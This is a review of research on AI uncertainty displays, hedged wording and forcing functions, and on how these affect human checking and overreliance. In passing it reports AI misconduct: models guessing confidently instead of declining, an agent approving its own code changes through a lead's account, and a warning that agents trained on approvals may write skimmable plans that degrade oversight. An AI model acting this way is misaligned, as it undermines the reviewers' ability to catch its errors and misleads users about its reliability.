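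U-Lens mainly helped people choose what to check. It did not reliably improve their verdicts on what they chose or the reasons they wrote down. Still, they probably found more errors with U-Lens than with the labels. They gave an average of 3.6 correct verdicts per text with U-Lens, nearly all about parts that contained an error. With the labels they gave 3.1, and some of those may have been about error-free parts.

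Because U-Lens ranked the doubtful items, located them more precisely and explained them, the experiment can't show which of these features made the difference. It also doesn't show that either display is better than none, since nobody reviewed a text without one.

The low number of wasted checks also depends on how common errors were in the texts. A small model wrote them, and the researchers excluded nearly flawless ones. When errors are common, most flags point to a real one. Only four of the analyst's 200 claims are wrong, so even with assistant B's flags, 17 of the 20 checks would confirm a correct claim. After a few weeks, the analyst might start to dismiss the flags, much as searchers who rarely find a target expect not to find one.

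Participants took the system's main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, and some avoided asking the original model because they expected it to defend its answer. Thirteen of the 18 said U-Lens had drawn their attention to details they would otherwise have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. Eight thought the cards had too much text or were repetitive.

Six participants worried that the highlights broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence." Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems that U-Lens had missed. Mei and colleagues did not measure how many errors people missed in unmarked text, so the interviews show that some users do not check it, but not how much harm this does.

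### When a display replaces checking

The U-Lens experiment required everyone to make five checks, so it couldn't show whether a display leads people to check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which people could click links and search the web. That experiment compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for the relations between pieces of information, and for the whole output.

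Marking individual tokens as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. One possible reason is that marking a few words as doubtful makes the rest look as if it has been checked. More agreement is an improvement if the AI is usually right, but these displays are meant to help people notice when it is wrong.

Showing uncertainty about relations instead led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They said they relied more on the AI, including on its indications of uncertainty, but they did not agree with it more often. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for looking things up. Fewer searches would be a good result if people had dropped only the unnecessary ones, but a display meant to direct checking has failed if people consult it instead of checking.

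The relation and whole-output displays also made people less confident in their own final answers, but token marking did not. Lower confidence could be a useful warning, but in this experiment it didn't lead people who saw the relation display to seek more outside evidence.

U-Lens also marks relations, but its cards suggest a specific way to check each item. That might prevent people from treating the mark as a verdict. To test this, researchers would need to let people use U-Lens without a fixed number of checks and compare them with people who see the same text unmarked.

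### How often current models guess

Any display that uses a model's own signals depends on how closely the model's apparent doubt matches its errors. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests one part of this, whether models decline to answer factual questions they would get wrong. Its current test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

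Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to the questions it fails to answer correctly, instead of giving a partial answer or none.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports the rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at the "high" setting, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes as the highest available for that model.

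Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first gives about 18 wrong answers to the other 30 questions, so roughly one in five of the answers a user sees is wrong. With a rate of 4%, the second gives about one wrong answer, or roughly one in 60. Someone relying on the first model has far more checking to do, although both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

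A low hallucination rate has to be considered alongside accuracy, because a model could reach zero by declining every question. The third-lowest rate on the benchmark page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of around 57%, about the same as Astra's.

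The test is also harder than most everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and many chatbots can search the web in practice. OpenAI's own figures for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, were much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance. OpenAI's 2% and Artificial Analysis' 59% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

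Models guess partly because of how developers test and train them. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure does better on average by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that this scoring reinforces overconfidence during training. The paper introduced a test whose net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident, the same threshold as under Marcoccia and colleagues' 10-cent rule.

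Models can improve a great deal at this. In November 2025, using the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy at the time, but its hallucination rate was 88%. The questions have changed since, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the new questions probably don't explain the whole difference between that 88% and Gemini 4 Argon's 4%.

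If the analyst's assistant became this good at declining, fewer errors would reach the analyst, but flags might be worse at finding those that did, because most would be answers the model gave with little sign of doubt. Highlights based on the same signs of doubt would tend to miss these errors too. Linked sources, or a program that recalculates the totals, could still expose them, because neither depends on how certain the model appeared.

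## Limiting how an assistant words its claims

A highlight or percentage beside an answer leaves its wording unchanged, so a guess can still read like an established fact. Designers can also deliberately limit the words, form or length in which a system may state its claims. This section calls such limits "constrained language", though that is not a settled technical term. Engineers use a similar phrase, "constrained decoding", for software that forces a model's output into a fixed format, such as valid code.

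Technical writers have long worked under limits of this kind, which they call controlled languages. Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry developed for aircraft maintenance manuals, restricts writers to an approved vocabulary and limits sentences in instructions to 20 words. These rules are meant to keep mechanics, many of whom are not native English speakers, from misreading instructions. But a clear instruction can still be wrong, and a controlled language doesn't show how sure the writer was, which an AI assistant's users also need to know.

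### Four kinds of limit

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an assistant why sales fell in March. The assistant has the sales figures and a note that a new checkout page went live on 1 March. It answers: "Sales fell 18% in March because the new checkout page confuses customers. I've seen this many times, and the numbers leave no doubt. Trust me, switch back today." Only the 18% figure comes from the data. The next table shows how the answer would read under four kinds of limit.

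| Limit | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| A fixed scale of probability words | Sales fell 18% in March. The new checkout page is likely to be the cause, and switching back is likely to help. |
| Separate labels for observation, inference and recommendation | **Observation:** Sales fell 18% in March, and a new checkout page went live on 1 March. **Inference:** The page may have caused the fall. **Recommendation:** Show half the visitors the old page for a week and compare sales. |
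| A limit on length and persuasion | Sales fell 18% in March because of the new checkout page. Switch back. |
| No human-like or authoritative phrasing | Sales fell 18% in March because the new checkout page confuses customers. Switching back will restore sales. |

The probability scale and the labels require the assistant to mark the cause as a guess. The other two limits only remove reasons to trust the guess too much, and the assistant still states it as a fact. A designer could combine several of these limits.

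The first two limits also demand more of the system. "Likely" is informative only if the system bases it on a sound estimate, and labels mislead if the system puts a guess under "Observation".

### Probability words

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already use fixed scales that tie words to probabilities. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls something "likely", it means a probability of at least 66%. Under the US intelligence agencies' analytic standards, the same word means 55% to 80%.

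*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people read five expressions consistently enough to support standard scales: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The next table compares official ranges with the median readings from a survey reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022). The survey used "highly" where the official scales use "very".

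| Phrase | Climate panel | US intelligence | Readers' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (highly) likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 20% |
| Very (highly) unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5% |

Every median falls within or on the edge of both official ranges. Individual readers vary much more, with a spread of 15 percentage points around the median for "unlikely" and 17 for "highly unlikely".

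Readers also interpret probability words less accurately when they appear in real sentences. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the climate panel's statements on people in 24 countries, who took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's definitions.

How people interpret a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. When the events were equally common, people gave the phrase a higher probability if the consequences were severe. "Likely" may therefore sound more probable in a sentence about liver failure than in one about a mild rash.

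An AI model may not use expressions of uncertainty the way its readers do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings each. They asked two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to answer test questions using these expressions, then converted the expressions into numbers based on the human ratings. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than chance, so a reader who took the model's hedges at face value would have been misled. The models also tended to use "possible" at higher confidence than a person would.

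Duan and colleagues address this by using a model's record to learn what each phrase means when that model uses it. They give every phrase a value between 0 and 1 and adjust the values until they best predict which answers were correct. If each answer contains only one phrase, the best value for a phrase is the share of answers containing it that were correct, apart from a correction that keeps the values of phrases with similar meanings close together. They include the correction because some phrases are too rare to give a reliable figure.

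A designer could use these values to translate a model's wording for readers. If the answers a model called "possible" turned out to be right 90% of the time, software could print "highly likely" instead, which the median reader takes to mean 90%. Duan and colleagues did not test their values on readers, and the studies of official scales did not use AI answers, so the combined design still needs testing.

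### Separating observation from inference

People in some professions already separate what they observe from what they conclude. A radiologist's report usually lists findings before the "impression", which is the radiologist's interpretation. US intelligence standards require analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements.

The separation could help users choose a suitable check. The shop owner can confirm the 18% in a minute by looking at the sales figures. To check the inference, the owner has to think of other explanations, such as a price rise or a late Easter. The recommendation also depends on how much the owner would lose by switching back unnecessarily.

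Such labels could also backfire if readers treat everything under "Observation" as verified. The AI experiments described below tested hedges, length and pronouns rather than labels, so they don't show whether labels help readers catch errors. To test this, an experiment could place some wrong inferences under each label and count how many readers noticed them.

### First-person hedges

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is a cruder signal than a position on a scale, but it strongly affects readers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on AI answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

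Phrases in between had less predictable effects. People relied on "I'm pretty sure" 52% of the time, "I'm fairly sure" 68% and "I'm quite sure" 92%, although many speakers would use the three interchangeably. They relied on "Most likely" as often as "I am sure", at 84%. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, a developer who lets a model choose freely among near-synonyms may unintentionally change how much people rely on it.

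In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges help people get the right answer. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which included links and were wrong on four of the eight questions. One group saw first-person hedges on half the answers ("I'm not sure, but it seems"), and another saw general ones ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so correct and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged.

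| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Wish to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. General hedges raised it by four, which could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. People in the general group agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, so they did notice the wording.

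Because the hedges were random, they can't have helped by pointing to the errors. They probably made people more careful in general, since accuracy in the first-person group was about as high on unhedged answers as on hedged ones. People in that group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

The benefit of hedging depends on how often the AI is wrong. People using an assistant that misled them half the time had plenty to gain from caution, but even with first-person hedges they did no better than people who had no AI. If the assistant were right 98% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers, so hedges would have to appear mainly on doubtful claims.

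### Length and confidence

Longer answers can seem more reliable than they are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read an AI's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old models.

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

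In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that varied in how sure they sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and in whether they came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. A typical answer without an explanation had nine words.

People's confidence closely followed the wording, and was lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure". They were also more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident with none. But the long explanations didn't help them recognise errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

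This supports limiting the length of explanations when readers can't judge the reasoning. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and an expert might have found a mistake in the longer explanations. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of persuasive fluency, because a longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which coherent language and a confident tone led users to overestimate a system's reliability, which is a reason to limit persuasion too.

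Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed their data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases where the two happened to match, such as a low-confidence answer with "I am not sure" or a high-confidence answer with "I am sure". In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

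People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, though. They were better at telling which AI answers to doubt, but had no better answers of their own. Hedges may have helped Kim and colleagues' participants more because they could search the internet when they doubted an answer.

An example from the second experiment shows a danger of ordering a model to hedge. Asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, the model correctly answered "velocity". When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The instruction was meant to change the tone, but it also produced a false argument. Designers would avoid this problem by adding the hedge separately, after the model has written its answer.

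### Human-like and authoritative wording

A rule against human-like phrasing would remove "I've seen this many times" from the assistant's answer to the shop owner, which would be an improvement because the assistant has no such experience. It's less clear that designers should ban the word "I".

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on whether wording makes a system seem more human. In one, a chatbot with a human name, informal language and conversational phrases seemed more human than a machine-like version, but the experiment couldn't show which feature was responsible. In another, empathetic language made a system seem more human when it presented itself as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. In a third, replacing "the system" with "I" didn't make the system seem more human overall. The change had small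 effects on how accurate or risky people thought the system was, sometimes in opposite directions.

Consistent with the third experiment, Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges did not make the AI seem more human than general hedges or no hedges. Banning first-person wording would therefore rule out the only hedges that reliably improved accuracy in their experiment, with little evidence of a benefit. Freire and colleagues recommend avoiding wording that suggests a human identity, felt emotions or personal opinions, but they do not treat every first-person sentence as equally risky.

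Authoritative phrases are a better target. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied 92% of the time on answers that began "With high certainty it's", compared with 68% for "I would answer it's". A designer could block such openings unless the system's record on similar questions justified them.

Freire and colleagues note that few studies vary human-like framing directly and that many involve only short tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that researchers have established the effects of wording under controlled conditions, whereas users of real chatbots meet many cues at once. For example, an assistant that avoids "I'm certain" may still seem certain because it has added six citations.

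### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Under the heading "Calibrated", the constitution says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has." It also says that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone violates honesty, and it lists unnecessary caveats among the faults of overcaution.

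In Claude's constitution, Anthropic judges reliance by whether a person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so it is fine for Claude to supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic also asks Claude to favour independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

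In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI asks the model to help users reflect on a choice without making it for them. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that the user will have second thoughts as the user's decision.

An earlier version of the Spec had a rule called "Express uncertainty". Mowshowitz lists it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as a guideline, a weak default that the context of a conversation can override. "Do not lie" was a stronger rule, which a user could override only explicitly.

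These rules are much looser than constrained language. Anthropic's constitution sets an aim and leaves the wording to the model, and OpenAI removed much of its detailed style guidance in its latest revision. A model that follows general principles can adapt its wording to a frightened patient or an impatient engineer. But readers can't look up what the model means by "probably", as they can with the climate panel's reports.

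A published rule also doesn't show how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude might not always live up to it, and promises to report the differences, for example in the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters.

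In Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly guessed when they didn't know the answer, which fits poorly with the rules on uncertainty. But the test doesn't show how confidently the models worded those guesses. A developer could test the wording by collecting thousands of answers that contain "probably" and counting how many are right.

### Objections

Users may stop noticing a phrase that appears in every answer. Kim and colleagues can't rule this out, because their participants saw only four hedged answers each. Frequent hedges are also less informative, even to an attentive reader. Suppose the analyst's assistant hedges 100 of its 200 claims, including all four wrong ones. If the analyst checked 20 of the hedged claims at random, they would find 0.64 errors on average, compared with 2.4 for assistant B's flags. Mei and colleagues point out that readers of long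 answers also have to work out which uncertain parts matter for their task. Limiting how many claims an assistant may hedge could help, if the assistant can tell which ones are most doubtful.

**Fixed forms lose information.** On the climate panel's scale, claims with a 90% and a 98% chance of being right are both "very likely". By the break-even rule, a two-minute check that finds 80% of errors is worthwhile for the first claim if an error would waste more than 25 minutes, but for the second only if it would waste more than 125 minutes. This is a serious defect for AI assistants, because most of their claims may fall near the top of the scale, where it has few words. Printing a number beside the phrase would restore the detail. The system also needs room for a short reason for the doubt, such as an old source or two conflicting ones, because a phrase can't explain it.

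**People often need a plain answer.** Someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level gains nothing from the hedge in "it seems to be about 100°C", and in an emergency a hedge could delay a correct action. This is a good reason not to hedge everything, and Anthropic's rule against conveying too little confidence reflects it. It is a weaker reason to reject a fixed scale, which can include "almost certain" or let the system state well-supported facts without a qualifier. The shop owner needs a plain statement that sales fell by 18% and a qualified one about the cause.

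**Users may prefer a system with fewer limits on its wording.** When Kim and colleagues' AI used first-person hedges, people's average rating of how much they wanted to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". A company that adopts such hedges might lose customers to a competitor whose AI sounds more confident. General hedges did not make people want to use the system less, but their effect on accuracy was less certain.

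But wanting to use that AI less was sensible, since it was wrong half the time and people did better without it. The scores also measure what people said they wanted after eight questions, not what they would choose over months of use. A developer could test whether constrained wording drives users away by offering two versions of an accurate assistant, one of which hedges only its doubtful claims, and seeing which one people keep using.

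## Designs that ask for the user's effort at chosen moments

Readers can skim past highlights and hedges such as "likely", so some designers add a step that makes users think before they see or accept an AI's answer. Researchers call this step a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" make doctors reconsider before they settle on a diagnosis.

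### Answer first, wait or ask

Suppose a manager wants an AI's help in choosing between three suppliers. The interface could add a forcing step in three ways:

- **Answer first.** The manager picks a supplier, then sees the AI's choice and can switch.
- **Wait.** The AI's choice appears after a delay, which gives the manager time to form an opinion.
- **On request.** The AI's choice stays hidden until the manager clicks to see it.

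Having users answer before they see the AI's answer is meant to counter anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants used an AI that was sometimes wrong to help them judge whether defendants were guilty. The AI's wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw those assessments before making their own judgement.

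Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained a swap, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. The researchers compared the forcing designs with two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with working without the AI. The next table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

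| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ reliably from one another. Other experiments suggest that hiding the answer until people ask for it isn't enough. Shaw and Nave's participants also saw their chatbot's answers only if they asked, and they still followed 80% of its wrong answers.

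Forcing didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, so it probably made people slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that people were correct on about 72% of those meals with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. If those estimates are right, forcing would reduce mistakes overall only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is very rough, but it is a reason not to add such steps to every answer from an assistant that is right 98% of the time. The loss of accuracy might be smaller for users who can look things up when in doubt instead of guessing.

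Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. On average, though, the differences in how much people trusted the forcing designs and wanted to use them could be due to chance, although people did rate these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale).

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, gained more from the forcing designs on the full task of choosing both ingredients. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised their success rate from 2% to 11%. Other participants' success rate rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove.

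Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, while many other methods had no effect or a negative one. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from those recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

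### Questions about an AI's plan

Most studies of overreliance have used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out. Professional work often involves long drafts, and many AI tools now present a plan with the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find its faults.

Their 214 participants did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising meeting minutes. For each task, an AI supplied a plan and a draft. In three of the five, the researchers had put an error into the plan, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants read both, rated whether they were ready to use, completed the step for their group, then rated them again and wrote feedback. The four groups were:

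- **Assumptions (45 people).** They chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking from a list or in their own words.
- **What-if (50 people).** They picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people).** They answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question.
- **No question (60 people).** They clicked "Proceed".

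The assumptions group overlooked the fewest errors and the what-if group the most. This difference was statistically reliable but small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). But neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore suggests that asking about assumptions works better than asking a what-if question, but not that either works better than asking no question.

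Ghosh and colleagues also report an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and it conflicts with the raw results. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the no-question group. Accuracy on tasks with errors was lower in the raw figures but higher in the adjusted analysis. Swapped labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback would explain both reversals. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence on either question.

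In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some of them to return to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. But users' opinions are a poor way to judge which design works. In the main experiment, people rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, although answering both did not reliably reduce overreliance.

### Help with planning before the AI writes

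A user can also do the extra thinking before the AI produces anything. A metacognitive scaffold is a set of prompts or controls that helps people plan and monitor their thinking. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues tested one with 297 US workers, who each wrote two professional briefs with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, 2026).

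For the first brief, 153 people had the scaffold. After they typed a request, one panel prompted them for the main message, the intended reader and what that reader should do. A second panel helped them break the task into parts and choose a structure. The other 144 people had an ordinary chat window beside their document. Neither group had the scaffold for the second brief.

| | Scaffold group | Control group |
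|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 min | 16.4 min |
| Mental load, first brief (out of 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 min | 10.6 min |
| Clarity and structure of prompts, second brief (out of 39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |

The scaffold group's first briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and their second briefs scored 0.21 higher. At those differences, a randomly chosen brief from the scaffold group would beat one from the control group about 58% of the time on the first task and 56% on the second. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. Human raters found a larger advantage in a sample of 107 briefs, but they saw the original formatting, which the researchers had removed for the AI.

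People with the scaffold rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. When Kewenig and colleagues asked three days later what the first brief had been about, 65% of the scaffold group remembered, compared with 46% of the control group. Only 159 people answered, and remembering a brief's topic is weak evidence of understanding it.

The study shows that planning can improve what people ask for and what they get, though it added about 11 minutes to the first brief. Despite a bonus for the best work, 40% of participants still prompted the AI with text copied largely from the second brief's instructions. The study didn't test whether people caught the AI's errors.

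Designers can also control when people can use AI. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) tested a program that decided when students could use AI during a reading task. In an experiment with 105 students, those with timed access did better on a test afterwards and judged their own performance more accurately than those with unrestricted access.

### Reviewing fewer things

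A forcing step on every answer adds to the work of checking. Selective review reduces that work by replacing many small decisions with a few larger ones.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before it starts, a scientist sees a single card listing the samples it may use, the objective, the method and a limit on the number of sample injections. Once the scientist approves the card, software checks every step against those limits without asking again. The scientist still has to judge whether the objective is right, because the agent inferred it from the scientist's message and may have misunderstood it.

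Asking users to approve a plan makes good use of their attention if they look at plans more closely than at single commands. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single commands, which suggests that they do. A person or a program then has to compare the agent's work with the plan. In the projects that *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) analyses, people approve the specification and plan, and an automatic check covers the files the agent changes.

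The approval also has to come from a person. The same paper cites a study of a financial technology start-up that had begun to require someone other than the author to review each code change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only approval was one that an AI agent submitted through the technical lead's account.

With batch review, the agent finishes a sensible unit of work and then shows all the changes at once. This removes interruptions and lets the reviewer see how the changes fit together, but the reviewer still has as much to read and may skim a very large batch. It also works only if the reviewer can still undo the changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends saved checkpoints for an agent's other actions as well as its code, so developers don't have to catch every problem in advance.

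Asking for approval only before irreversible actions takes much less of the user's time than asking before every action. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon, two of them irreversible. Spending ten seconds on every request would take about 33 minutes, while spending two minutes on each irreversible action would take four minutes. The developer has to list the irreversible actions in advance, and any left off the list will go ahead without approval.

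Some designs also ask for review when something unexpected happens. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests unusual behaviour and rising costs as triggers. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent looks for important choices that the plan leaves open and asks the user about any it can't resolve. This saves the user from routine questions, but the agent won't ask about a misunderstanding it hasn't noticed.

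Automatic tests can take over checks that don't require judgement. The next table shows what each arrangement leaves for people to do.

| Arrangement | Work it removes | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | Deciding on each step separately | Whether the plan serves the real goal |
| Review a batch | Responding to repeated interruptions | Whether the changes fit together and anything is missing |
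| Approve only irreversible actions | Approving steps that someone can undo | Whether this action should happen, with these details |
| Run automatic tests | Repeating mechanical checks | Whether the tests cover what matters |

Most of these designs are proposals or examples from working systems, without comparisons of how many errors people catch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes, but does not establish, that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. The paper also leaves open whether previewing an action's effects improves decisions or only increases confidence.

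### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem goes beyond badly timed requests. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising AI agents requires attention, critical judgement and expertise, all of which weaken with extended use of AI. They add that training agents on users' approvals could make this worse. An approval from a tired user would count as a success, so the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

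This is a position paper, and the training loop is a possibility that the researchers have not tested. Some of their evidence is weak, including the small study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Much of the rest concerns people using AI to do a task rather than supervising it. The narrower claim that people stop examining repeated requests has better support, and many of the proposed remedies would make sense even if the thesis were wrong.

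The paper groups its remedies into six categories, shown in the next table with the main evidence for each.

| Category | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Answering first, questions about assumptions | Tested on AI users, with mixed results |
| Decision design | Batch review, automatic checks, limits on what an agent may do | Design proposals and developers' accounts |
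| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors, tracking review times | Borrowed from baggage screening and medical imaging |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI | Borrowed from aviation and education |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Borrowed from vigilance experiments |
| Role design | Reviewers who gain nothing from approving | Reasoning about incentives |

**Planted errors** show whether reviewers are still paying attention. If a reviewer misses them, an employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command used a planted error to measure how people review, but didn't test whether planted errors improve their reviewing. In the experiments with probe trials, searchers improved mainly at finding the kind of target the probes contained. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is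 a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who are judged by time spent could leave the page open without reading it.

**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The best evidence for it is indirect. A half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's clock test, but a different task might not be as restful.

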